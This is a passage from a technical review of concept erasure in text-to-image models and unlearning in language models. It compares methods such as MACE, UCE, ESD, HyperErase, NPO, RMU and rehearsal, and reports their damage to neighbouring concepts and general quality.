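| With adapters, averaged | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With adapters, merged by formula | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Full MACE, adapters trained on later steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Averaging the adapters removed the targets almost completely, but it also removed two thirds of the celebrities the model was meant to keep. The merging formula did less damage, though this may be partly because it erased the targets less thoroughly. Training on the later steps improved both erasure and retention. Lu and colleagues report that it helps most when names on the list overlap with other names, which suggests that shared names cause much of the damage to kept celebrities.

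Full MACE still lost 9 points on the kept celebrities. They are all neighbors of the removed concepts, so this figure doesn't measure any damage to less closely related concepts.

### Neighbors or everything?

The usual check for general damage, on captions of ordinary scenes, uses two scores. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better. FID compares the generated pictures with real photographs, and lower is better. An image network turns every picture into a vector, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) vectors:

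$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Papers compute FID on different numbers of pictures and with different settings, so figures are comparable only within one paper.

Lu and colleagues removed the styles of 100 artists and kept 100 others. ESD-x is the version of ESD that changes only the cross-attention layers.

| Method | CLIP, erased artists | CLIP, kept artists | CLIP, ordinary scenes | FID, ordinary scenes |
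|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.6 | 28.9 | 31.3 | 14.0 |
| ESD-x | 20.9 | 21.2 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| UCE | 21.3 | 25.7 | 19.2 | 77.7 |
| MACE | 22.6 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 12.7 |

ESD-x damaged the neighbors, lowering the score for kept artists nearly as much as the score for erased ones, but it changed ordinary scenes little. UCE kept more of the artists but ruined ordinary scenes, probably because it did not protect them, as in the invented example. In the celebrity test, UCE protected only 100 concepts, and ordinary scenes deteriorated badly once there were more than ten targets. If it protected the 100 kept artists in the same way, ordinary scenes were on neither the target list nor the protected list.

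MACE did little harm by any of these scores. However, the ordinary captions came from MS-COCO, and MACE's merging formula protects text from that collection, which explains part of its good result on those captions.

Lu and colleagues tested the removal of 1, 5, 10 and 100 celebrities. UCE's accuracy on the celebrities meant to be kept fell rapidly when more than ten were removed. MACE's overall score declined noticeably between 10 and 100 removals, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could limit the method when thousands of concepts must be removed. That score averages erasure and preservation, so a drop in either could explain the decline.

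### One at a time, all at once or in sequence

In *HyperErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied ESD to the same 14 concepts in three ways. The concepts were nudity, three artists and ten objects, including a church, a golf ball and a parachute. The table reports results for nudity, which they measured by counting exposed body parts in images generated from 4,703 risky prompts.

| Removal | Exposed body parts | FID | CLIP |
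|---|---|---|---|
| None | 621 | 17.8 | 31.1 |
| Nudity alone | 357 | 17.1 | 30.5 |
| All 14 jointly | 204 | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| All 14 in sequence, nudity first | 0 | 198.9 | 17.3 |
| All 14 in sequence, nudity last | 1 | 170.8 | 18.6 |

Sequential removal left the generator hardly able to draw anything, so it drew no nudity. The same happened when an artist or an object came first or last in the sequence, with FID between 118 and 199. Joint removal moderately damaged ordinary scenes and made erasure uneven. The count of body parts fell further than when nudity was the only target, but the rate at which erased objects still appeared rose from 3.6% to 18.1%.

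These results show general damage and changes in erasure strength, but not the effect on neighbors, because Sun and colleagues did not measure kept concepts after the joint and sequential removals. Extra training may also have contributed to the collapse, along with the order. If each removal in the sequence got as much training as a removal on its own, the final model had about 14 times as much training as the model with only nudity removed.

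The comparison is also used to promote a rival method, and its baseline is ESD, which has no protection for other concepts, rather than UCE or MACE. It is good evidence against running ESD repeatedly on the same model but weak evidence about sequential removal in general.

### A separate adapter for each prompt

The rival method, HyperErase, creates an adapter for each prompt instead of putting all the removals into one set of weights. Sun and colleagues first run ESD on each target separately, starting from the original model, and save 50 versions of the resulting adapter. They then train a second network to produce an adapter from a text description of the target. Given a user's prompt, this network produces the adapter that the generator uses to make the picture.

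The length of the list made little difference. With lists of 3, 5, 10 and 14 concepts, the counts of exposed body parts were 348, 349, 355 and 359, close to the 357 from ESD on nudity alone. FID stayed around 17.

Sequential training still caused forgetting, but in the second network rather than the generator. When that network was trained to remove nudity first and the other 13 concepts afterwards, it lost the ability to remove nudity, and the count rose to 666, more than in the original model. The generator kept its quality because its weights never changed. A developer who adds targets later would therefore need to retrain the network on the whole list or recheck every earlier removal.

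HyperErase may change images for prompts outside the list, although it is supposed to leave them almost unchanged. On ordinary scenes, it got an FID of 17.0 and a CLIP score of 30.6, compared with 17.8 and 31.1 for the original model. Its scores almost exactly match those of a model from which ESD has removed nudity. The second network could also treat a neighbor as a target and write a Clinton adapter for a prompt about Murray, but Sun and colleagues did not test for this. Anyone who has the files can skip that network and use the original generator, just as they could skip a filter.

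### Weaker erasure

Removing many concepts at once can also leave some of them in place. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds the layers that respond most to a target and retrains only those. They removed nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks and parachutes, first separately and then together.

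When the targets were removed separately, they were absent from an average of 96.2% of the pictures that should have shown them, compared with 83.9% when they were removed together. Most of the drop came from nudity, whose absence rate fell from 94% to 65%, and churches, whose rate fell from 88% to 67%. The other three stayed at 89.5% or higher. The average obscures the result for nudity, which still appeared in about a third of the pictures that should have shown it.

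Li and colleagues measured the effect on kept concepts only when Van Gogh was the sole target removed. The share of pictures that lacked the requested style rose from 6% to 23% for five other artists, and the share that lacked the requested object rose from 0.7% to 3% for five unrelated objects. It is unknown whether removing five targets together would have done more harm. It might have done less, since a method that removes its targets less thoroughly usually does less damage to other concepts.

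### How the damage grows

The best measurements of how collateral forgetting grows come from Tu and colleagues, who used MACE to remove lists of celebrities and objects. After each removal, they generated eight pictures of each of 100 kept objects and 100 kept celebrities. Each score is the percentage of these pictures that an automatic classifier labeled correctly, so it measures only what the model retained. The average in the first row also includes the concepts they later removed.

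| Removed | Kept objects | Kept celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.37 | 86.75 |
| 10 objects | 92.87 | 83.87 |
| 10 objects and 10 celebrities | 81.25 | 81.62 |
| 20 objects | 79.87 | 81.00 |
| 20 objects and 20 celebrities | 59.12 | 76.62 |

The kept objects lost about 4.5 points after ten removals, 16 to 17.5 after twenty, and 38 after forty. A developer who tested ten removals and assumed steady growth would have predicted a loss of about 18 points after forty, less than half the actual loss. The invented example with four perpendicular targets showed the same pattern, where the model had some margin to lose before its answers changed.

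Removing concepts related to the kept ones did not clearly do more harm than removing unrelated ones. Adding ten celebrities to a list of ten objects to be removed lowered accuracy on the kept objects by 11.6 points, from 92.87% to 81.25%. Adding ten more objects instead lowered it by 13.0 points. Each score is based on 800 pictures, so a difference of 1.4 points could easily be chance. Accuracy on the kept celebrities fell slightly more when the added targets were objects than when they were other celebrities. This suggests that much of the damage came from merging many adapters into the same matrices, regardless of which concepts the adapters removed.

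But these averages could hide heavy damage to close neighbors. Nine of the 30 objects on Tu and colleagues' full removal list are birds, and so are ten of the 100 kept objects, including the toucan and the hummingbird. If the model had become much worse at drawing the kept birds than at drawing unrelated objects such as pool tables, the average would barely show it. A better test would remove ten birds from one copy of the model and ten unlike objects from another, then compare how well each copy draws the kept birds.

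FID, the usual check, did not detect the damage. It stayed between 18.0 and 18.8 in all four removals, even as accuracy on kept objects fell by a third. Tu and colleagues computed it on the captions least related to the targets, and MACE protects text from the same collection. FID also doesn't measure whether a picture shows the right thing, so a convincing photograph of the wrong animal may not worsen the score.

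A test in *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It used only ordinary captions, so the neighbors may have fared worse than the scores suggest. ActErase leaves the weights alone and overwrites some of the model's internal activations with ones recorded from harmless prompts. To remove several concepts, it overwrites every position that matters to any of them. With 1, 3, 5 and 10 objects removed, FID was 20.9, 21.0, 20.1 and 21.1, and the CLIP score was 30.7, 30.4, 30.2 and 30.4. These figures are nearly flat, although the paper describes them as a decline. The original model had an FID of 17.0, so almost all of the measured loss came with the first object.

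### Losing the broader category

Removing related concepts may do the most damage to what they have in common. Tu and colleagues show sample pictures in which Stable Diffusion gets worse at drawing "person" as the list of erased celebrities grows. They argue that each removal suppresses some features specific to one face and some that all faces share. In the editing formula, each removal also changes "person" slightly, and these changes are in similar directions, so they add up instead of canceling.

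Their numbers support this less well than their pictures do. They report a CLIP score averaged over all the broader categories, which include "bird", "monument" and "dog" as well as "person". With MACE, adding 20 celebrities to a list of 20 objects lowered this average only from 25.93 to 25.91, though the average might hide a sharp loss for "person" alone.

ActErase provides a second example. When Sun and colleagues removed violence, self-harm, sexual content and shocking images together, the model almost stopped drawing people, which had not happened when they removed only nudity. Those concepts often involve people, and removing ten dissimilar objects had little effect on ordinary scenes. These results fit the idea that removing related concepts together erodes the category they share, but Sun and colleagues observed the loss of people in sample pictures and did not count how often it happened.

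### Grouping targets and protecting their category

Tu and colleagues designed a method to prevent this loss. They group the targets by similarity and ask a language model to name each group's category. Jays, macaws and bald eagles become "bird", and all the celebrities become "person". Each group shares one adapter, and a formula like MACE's then merges the adapters.

The protection comes from how they build the adapter. For an input $h$, the layer's output becomes

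$$Wh+AB\,h$$

The matrix $B$ reduces the input to a few numbers, and $A$ turns those numbers into a change in the output. Tu and colleagues collect the vectors of texts that describe the category, find the main directions these vectors span, and choose a $B$ that maps those directions to zero. They then freeze $B$ and train only $A$. For a prompt about a person, $Bh$ is close to zero, so the adapter adds almost nothing, whatever $A$ learns.

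Suppose "person" is (1, 0), Clinton is (0.6, 0.8) and Murray is (0.8, 0.6). If $B$ ignores the first direction, it returns 0 for "person", 0.8 for Clinton and 0.6 for Murray. Murray then receives 75% of Clinton's change, down from 96% in the UCE example. Protecting the category helps its other members somewhat, because it blocks the change that would reach Murray through being a person, but not the change that reaches him through other features he shares with Clinton. The guarantee also applies only to each adapter separately. Merging the adapters only approximates their outputs, so it can bring back some of the damage.

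After removing 20 objects and 20 celebrities, this method kept 73.9% accuracy on the other objects, compared with 59.1% for MACE. On the other celebrities, it kept 82.0%, compared with 76.6% for MACE. It also left slightly fewer of the targets in place than MACE did, so weaker erasure doesn't explain its higher accuracy.

With this method, related targets did more harm. Adding ten celebrities to a removal list of ten objects lowered the score for the kept objects by 6.4 points, while adding ten more objects lowered it by 10.9. This is possibly because the ten celebrities share a single adapter here, whereas MACE trains one for each. If so, grouping removes some of the interference from merging, and what remains depends more on how close the targets are to the kept concepts.

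The choice of $B$ matters less than the theory suggests. Ordinary adapters, in which both matrices are trained, scored 25.19 for broader categories. Freezing a random $B$ raised the score to 26.08, and freezing the specially chosen one raised it to 26.21. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the adapters less freedom to change the model, and only a small part from steering them away from the category.

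## Removing a whole body of knowledge from a language model

Developers who want a language model to forget hazardous biology have no list of specific names to remove, so they usually collect text about the field and train the model further on it, with an objective that makes the model perform worse on that text.

### Three training objectives

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. A language model's loss on a text of $T$ tokens is

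$$\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. With $F$ as the forget set, $R$ as the retain set and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, the training minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\ell(x)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\ell(x)$$

The first term raises the loss on the forget set, and the second keeps it low on the retain set. Pure gradient ascent sets $\lambda$ to zero. The loss has no maximum. It is 6.9 for a token with a probability of one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million, and training keeps raising it just as strongly. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, caps the loss for this reason.

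Negative preference optimization (NPO), a method from 2024, adds a brake. It compares the probability of a whole text in the changed model, $p_\theta(x)$, with its probability in the original model, $p_0(x)$, and minimizes

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

If $r$ is the ratio of a text's current probability to its original probability, the method multiplies that text's gradient in gradient ascent by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, up to a constant factor. With $\beta=1$, this multiplier starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as it was, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. A smaller $\beta$ makes the multiplier fall more slowly. Developers often add a retain term here too.

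Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal vectors instead of its final probabilities. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the changed model's representation of a text at one layer, $h_0(x)$ the original model's, and $u$ a fixed random direction. RMU minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\|^2$$

The numbers $c$ and $\alpha$ set the length of the random vector and the weight of the retain set. After training, any text about the target field produces much the same meaningless vector, which gives later layers little information about what the text says.

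These objectives explicitly protect neighboring concepts only if the retain set contains them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used RMU to remove medicine, with medical research articles as the forget set and text from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, as the retain set. A biology paper looks much more like a medical article than an old book, and nothing in that objective protects the model's knowledge of biology.

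In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu and colleagues compared gradient ascent and NPO on RWKU's questions about famous people, using Llama 3 8B. The first two columns measure overlap with the correct answers.

| Method | Targets | Neighbors | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 33.9 | 73.4 | 63.2 |

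Gradient ascent lowered scores on neighboring concepts by 7.8 points, almost as much as the 8.5 points it removed from the targets. NPO lowered neighbor scores by 15.5 points and target scores by 45.4, so it did much less damage to neighbors for each point it removed, but more damage in total. Training on the retain set recovered little more than a point. Scores on the general exam barely changed.

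### A field without an edge

It is harder to decide what counts as hazardous biology than to list the people a model should forget. Ronchetti notes that designing a vaccine candidate and making a virus more transmissible involve the same technical vocabulary. Ronchetti also argues that a model represents the two similarly in its early and middle layers, and that the representations diverge mainly in later layers.

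*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) ranks Wikipedia articles by their similarity to "Influenza B virus", and the ranking has no point where weapons knowledge stops and ordinary medicine starts. The first ten or so articles are about other flu viruses. Avian influenza and viral pneumonia come next, then the common-cold viruses, and herd immunity and DNA sequencing appear somewhere after the 250th article. Articles past the 500th are unrelated, such as one on database software.

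Some loss of harmless knowledge may also be necessary. Rinberg and colleagues cite an argument that a model can rebuild a removed ability by combining harmless pieces of knowledge. If so, a thorough removal would have to include some of those pieces.

### Damage by distance

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten fields by similarity and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each field. They then removed each of the 100 sets from a fresh copy of the model and tested that copy on passages from all ten fields. They did this with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and three methods: gradient ascent without a retain term, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to forget.

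The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages from the same field and 2.4 times on passages from other fields. The order was the same for every combination of model and method. NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage to the other passages, but they also raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%, so they had removed much less.

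Perplexity can rise without the model answering fewer questions correctly, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and tested the Llama models changed by gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on passages from the same field and 2.9 on passages from other fields. This is the same order as in the perplexity results, but the same-field passages lost only 0.7 points more than those from other fields. Most of the harm to neighbors in this experiment was therefore general damage, as one would expect from gradient ascent with no constraint to preserve other knowledge.

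### Predicting the damage before removal

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage from the texts alone. For a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$, they predict

$$\rho=\frac{\log\left(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

where PPL is perplexity. A value of 0 means that the evaluation set escaped, and 1 means that it suffered as much as the forget set. The Llama averages above work out to about 0.81 for the same field and 0.54 for other fields.

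The predictor uses 80 measurements of the two sets, such as text length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the sets' average embeddings (vectors from a separate text encoder). Su and colleagues repeatedly fitted three standard statistical models to nine of the fields and predicted the results for the field left out. The best of the three explained 82% to 87% of the variation in $\rho$ in five of the six combinations of language model and unlearning method, and 53% in the sixth, NPO on Qwen.

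A tenth field, held out throughout, was a harder test. The best predictor on that field explained between 58% and 89%, but it was chosen after the results were known. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the predictor that had done best on the first nine fields explained only 50% on the tenth.

Su and colleagues recommend using the method to rank the pairs by risk, but it is less clear how well it does this. They report a rank correlation of 0.93 for gradient ascent in one place and 0.54 in another, apparently with the same procedure, and don't explain the difference. In the second analysis, using only the distance and similarity between the average embeddings gave a correlation of 0.43, so developers could get a fair part of the benefit without a predictor by measuring how close the forget set is to the knowledge they most want to keep.

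The predictor also has to be trained on earlier removals with the same model and method, and Su and colleagues ran 100 for each combination. That could be worthwhile for a company that handles a steady stream of removal requests, but it won't help someone who plans to remove hazardous biology once.

### Effects on related topics

RippleBench tests the hazardous biology case. Rinberg and colleagues reduced WMDP-Bio, a standard set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, to 584 topics. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles and had a language model write five questions about each article, which gave 352,961 different questions. They tested eight published versions of Llama 3 8B, each with hazardous biology removed by a different method.

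All eight methods reduced accuracy most on topics close to the target, and with nearly all of them, accuracy recovered on more distant topics, though at different rates. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the field, accuracy recovered smoothly. With TAR, which aims to make the removal hard to reverse, and GradDiff, a form of gradient ascent with a retain term, accuracy dropped steeply and stayed low even on distant topics. Earlier evaluations of the same models had used MMLU and reported minimal losses.

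The models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the most similar articles. Better scores on those articles can mean that the removal was incomplete. For example, the nearest article to "2001 anthrax attacks" is "Anthrax weaponization", which a developer would surely want removed. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress answers to particular questions more than the knowledge behind them. A method can therefore leave part of the target in place while damaging harmless topics that are less closely related to it.

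Damage may be more concentrated near the targets than the curves suggest. The 584 topics are close to one another, so an article far from anthrax can be right next to influenza. Each question counts at every distance where it occurs, nearly eight distances on average, which flattens the curves. The answer key also adds some noise, because the right answer is C in 44% of the questions and A in only 10%. Two equally broken models could score very differently if one always picked C and the other always picked A.

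Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on other models and found nearly identical curves, which suggests that the pattern of damage depends more on the method than on the model. The evidence covers four model families for ELM but only two for RMU.

### Larger forget sets

There is little evidence on how the size of the forget set affects what the model retains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that general usefulness fell more noticeably as the forget set grew from 50 to 100 facts, but these two sizes are too close together to show much about how the loss changes with size.

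Collateral forgetting depends on which facts are removed as well as how many. A model can sometimes deduce a removed fact from others that it still knows, so a thorough developer may remove those supporting facts too. But supporting facts have neighbors of their own, which may also be damaged. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compared removal with and without the supporting facts on Qwen3.5 27B, using 236 training examples for each approach. With all five methods tested, including the supporting facts made removal more effective but lowered the score for local knowledge. That score was 0.745 rather than 0.857 with gradient ascent, and 0.777 rather than 0.870 with NPO.

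### One request after another

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared handling removal requests one after another with removing the same sets separately, at a similar level of forgetting. Each request reduced the model's usefulness more when it was part of a sequence, and the loss grew as the sequence went on.

This is worse than the decline that *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, warns about. In its example, a model loses 3% of its remaining usefulness with each request, so each loss is slightly smaller than the one before, and the total loss after twenty requests is about 45%.

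In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test. They wrote 600 invented passages (personal details, text in the style of copyrighted works, and harmful content such as rumors), taught them to a model, and then removed up to 300 in sequence. Because the passages were new, they could approximate the retrained reference with little compute by teaching a second copy of the model only the passages to keep. The table shows how closely each changed model matched that reference on the kept passages, where 1 is a perfect match. "NPO with KL" adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set.

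| Model and method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 | MMLU after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO with KL | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, gradient ascent | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, NPO | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 72.1 |
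| Qwen3 14B, NPO with KL | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 76.5 |

The reference models scored 66.0 and 80.0 on MMLU, while gradient ascent reduced Llama's score to chance level. NPO preserved most of Llama's general knowledge but almost none of its match on the kept passages, which are similar in kind to the targets. That gap may overstate the risk to ordinary neighboring concepts, because the model had only just learned these passages and new knowledge may be more fragile than old. The scores for NPO with KL are probably too favorable, since the penalty seems to protect the same passages that the test uses.

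Collateral forgetting gets worse when removal requests resemble each other. Gradient ascent continues after the target is gone, so a second request about the same material pushes the model further in the same direction, and words that the requests share become less and less likely everywhere. The earlier projection argument, by which a target that nearly duplicates a previous one should add little damage, rests on the assumption that each removal stops once the target is gone. When Xu and colleagues stopped filtering out redundant parts of requests in their own method, the match on kept passages after 60 requests fell from 0.88 to 0.76.

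Even a few removal requests can damage the knowledge a model is meant to keep. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports four successive removals of news articles with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. The score for kept knowledge fell 37%, from 0.475 after the first removal to 0.298 after the fourth. The forgetting score meanwhile rose from 0.556 to 1.000, so some of that loss came from more thorough removal. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports that NPO also performed reasonably well at first and then deteriorated as invented authors were removed in steps.

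*ICCU* (2026) requires that the final model not depend on the order of the requests. Ordinary sequential training does not guarantee this. The survey suggests restarting from the original model with the full list of requests each time, which takes more computing.

### Well-known and obscure neighbors

The main study of whether well-known facts survive better than obscure ones is *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026). Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, linking facts that share a person, place or thing. They trained models on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, and tested facts up to five links away that the model had previously answered correctly. All four models were more likely to get popular facts wrong after this training than obscure ones, even though they had seen the popular facts more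 often. Training on a false version of a popular fact also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, though this was clear in only one model.

I would be cautious about applying this to removal.

The models were learning new answers, not losing old ones, and their answers on about 36% of all the tested facts became wrong, which suggests heavy general damage. Zhang and colleagues also define a fact's popularity unusually, by how many facts share its answer. The country of an obscure French village is therefore a popular fact, because its answer is "France". A model can get such a question right by guessing a common answer, and a lucky guess is easily disrupted. The study therefore doesn't establish that facts about Bill Murray are more at risk than facts about a little-known actor.

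Facts targeted for removal seem harder to erase if the model saw them often in training. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trained a tiny model on biographies and then made it unlearn people's employers. When accuracy on direct questions had dropped by a similar amount for frequent and rare facts, the model still completed the biographies about 20% more accurately for the frequent ones.

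### Erased or harder to reach?

The same experiment offers some of the best evidence on whether forgotten neighboring facts are still in the model. The unlearning used questions and answers. On kept facts outside the retain set, accuracy fell by 25% when the model had to answer questions, but by only 10% when it had to complete a biography. Much of the knowledge evidently remained, and the training had mostly damaged the model's ability to produce it in reply to a question. Accuracy on the retain set never fell below 99%, so testing only those facts would have missed the damage.

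Refusal training on RWKU hurt neighbors much more on ordinary questions than on fill-in-the-blank sentences. With NPO, the losses in Xu and colleagues' figures are nearly equal, at 14.5 points on questions and 16.4 on blanks, so changing the format does not recover the lost knowledge. That knowledge may still be in the weights, since both formats name the same person and could depend on the same damaged representation.

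Quick recovery under further training is another sign that knowledge remains in a model. Rathi and Radford compared models treated with RMU to models whose training data had been filtered to exclude medical text. The RMU model started out much worse at predicting medical articles than the filtered models, but it caught up with an ordinary model sooner. At the largest size, 1.8 billion weights, it needed one-thirteenth as much training text to catch up as the most thoroughly filtered model. Ronchetti found that a model changed by ordinary gradient ascent regained half of its lost ability within 30 training steps.

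Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, examined the internal representations of image classifiers for traces of a deleted class. After one method, SCRUB, the classifier recognized no images from the deleted class and 99% of images from the others. But these accuracy figures did not show how its representations differed from those of retrained models. For the deleted class, the similarity was only 0.52, while another retrained model scored 0.80. For the kept classes, the representations had shifted, on average, in a direction somewhat opposed to the shift that retraining causes.

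These recovery experiments all tested targets, and none measured how quickly neighboring concepts come back. They show that unlearning can hide knowledge, but not that it hid knowledge of the neighbors. The closest evidence is from RippleBench, where accuracy near the target fell sharply early in ELM's training and then partly recovered as training continued. Knowledge that returns without being retaught was probably never erased, although the retain text may have helped restore it.

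A developer could test this directly by retraining the model on half of the damaged neighboring concepts and checking the other half. If the untrained half also recovered, the removal probably damaged the model's access to that knowledge rather than erasing it. The developer would then have to retest the removed concepts, because the retraining may restore them too.

### Models that never saw the data

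Models trained on filtered data show how much neighboring subjects suffer when a model never learns a subject in the first place. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights from scratch, leaving out medicine while trying to keep biology. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They were slightly weaker in biology, but no weaker in other sciences or the humanities. This agrees with Shilov and colleagues' result for models trained without biology, and suggests that a small loss in closely related subjects is hard to avoid. It doesn't show whether RMU would have harmed biology more, because filtering and RMU were compared only on medicine.

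The filtered models lost more biology when the filter was coarser. Removing whole documents also removes harmless text, such as an article on crops that mentions vaccines in passing. Removing only the medical words and phrases weakened the models just as much in medicine but did less harm to biology. So there is no single retrained reference model for a field of knowledge. A coarse filter produces a reference that is worse at biology, and an unlearned model will look less damaged when compared with it.

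Knowledge can also be kept out of the shared weights without filtering. Shilov and colleagues reserved a group of weights for biology and then deleted it. The resulting model took 350 steps of further training to relearn the subject, the same as a strictly filtered model. *DETER* (2026) suppresses a subject throughout training, which by the paper's measure made the subject more than twice as hard to bring back as either filtering or RMU did, with limited harm to other abilities. Both methods must be chosen before training, so developers can't use them to repair a model that is already trained.

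## How to protect neighboring concepts during removal

A developer who has to change an already trained model can protect neighboring concepts by rehearsing them during the removal or by limiting the directions in which the weights may move. The developer can also leave the shared weights unchanged and activate an eraser only when a prompt involves a removed concept. This section covers rehearsal first because most removal methods already train on some retained data, and someone has to choose that data.

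### Rehearsal in image generators

Rehearsal, also called replay, trains the model during the removal to keep its old outputs for concepts that should stay. Random retain data spends most of this training on concepts that were never at risk. George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, look for the concepts at risk by measuring how similarly the generator treats two prompts. They give it the same noisy pictures with prompt $a$ and then with prompt $b$, and compare the noise it predicts:

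$$d(a,b)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\epsilon(z_k,t_k,a)-\epsilon(z_k,t_k,b)\big\|^2$$

Here $z_k$ is a noisy picture and $t_k$ is the stage of image generation. A language model lists concepts related to the target, and the method rehearses the ten closest by this distance, mixed with random prompts. It also uses the distance to choose a replacement for each prompt about the target, so "apple on board" might become "peach on board". A penalty limits how far the weights move. The method recomputes the distances before each removal because the previous removal changed the model.

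George and colleagues removed ten concepts, including Brad Pitt, Van Gogh's style, apples and Mickey Mouse, from Stable Diffusion one after another, and averaged the results over five removal orders. A model that can interpret images judged the pictures. The original Stable Diffusion scored 89%.

| After ten removals | Targets removed | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
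| MACE | 97% | 3% | 2% |
| ESD-x | 96% | 9% | 8% |
| Full new method | 92% | 74% | 87% |
| Without rehearsal | 92% | 39% | 78% |
| Without the weight penalty | 91% | 61% | 85% |

Without rehearsal, the generator lost far more of the related concepts than of the unrelated ones. Rehearsal nearly doubled how much it kept of the related ones. But the experiment only compared rehearsal with no rehearsal, so it doesn't show that rehearsing nearby data works better than rehearsing random data. The test prompts were new, but some of the concepts in them may have been rehearsed.

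Text similarity was a poor substitute for similarity in the model. When George and colleagues ranked concepts by the similarity of their text representations, the generator kept 61% of related concepts instead of 74%. That version also chose its replacements by text similarity, so rehearsal may explain only part of the difference.

A trial that stopped after one removal would have been misleading. At that point, a version of the method that used a fixed replacement for every prompt kept 88% of related concepts, slightly more than the full method's 84%. After ten removals, the fixed-replacement version kept 41%.

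Each removal takes about an hour on three H100 chips and needs a second copy of the model in memory. Styles remain harder to remove cleanly than objects or people, because they share features with many of the concepts being kept. Nobody knows yet whether the method still works after hundreds of removals.

A fixed rehearsal list can also miss a vulnerable concept. Adversarial preservation, which Bui and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead searches repeatedly during removal for the concept whose output the current update disturbs most, and trains the model to preserve that output. The search slows training, and the method can protect only concepts in the vocabulary it searches. George and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

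### Rehearsal in language models

In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu and colleagues provide the comparison that is missing for image generators. They rank the $n$ retained examples by how close their representations are to the forget set, and draw the example with rank $r$ in proportion to

$$w=1+\beta\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{r}{\alpha n}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of examples that count as near and $\beta$ sets how much more often they appear. With 1,000 examples, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=4$, the nearest example comes up about five times as often as a distant one, and the nearest 200 make up 43% of the training draws instead of 20%. The ranking takes one pass through the retain set. It barely changed during training, so there was no need to repeat it.

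Xu and colleagues added this sampling to two versions of their unlearning method that had drawn retained examples evenly. On RWKU, the score for neighboring concepts rose from 61.6 to 67.7 in one version and from 65.3 to 71.1 in the other. The unedited model scored 87.6, so the sampling recovered about a quarter of the loss in both versions.

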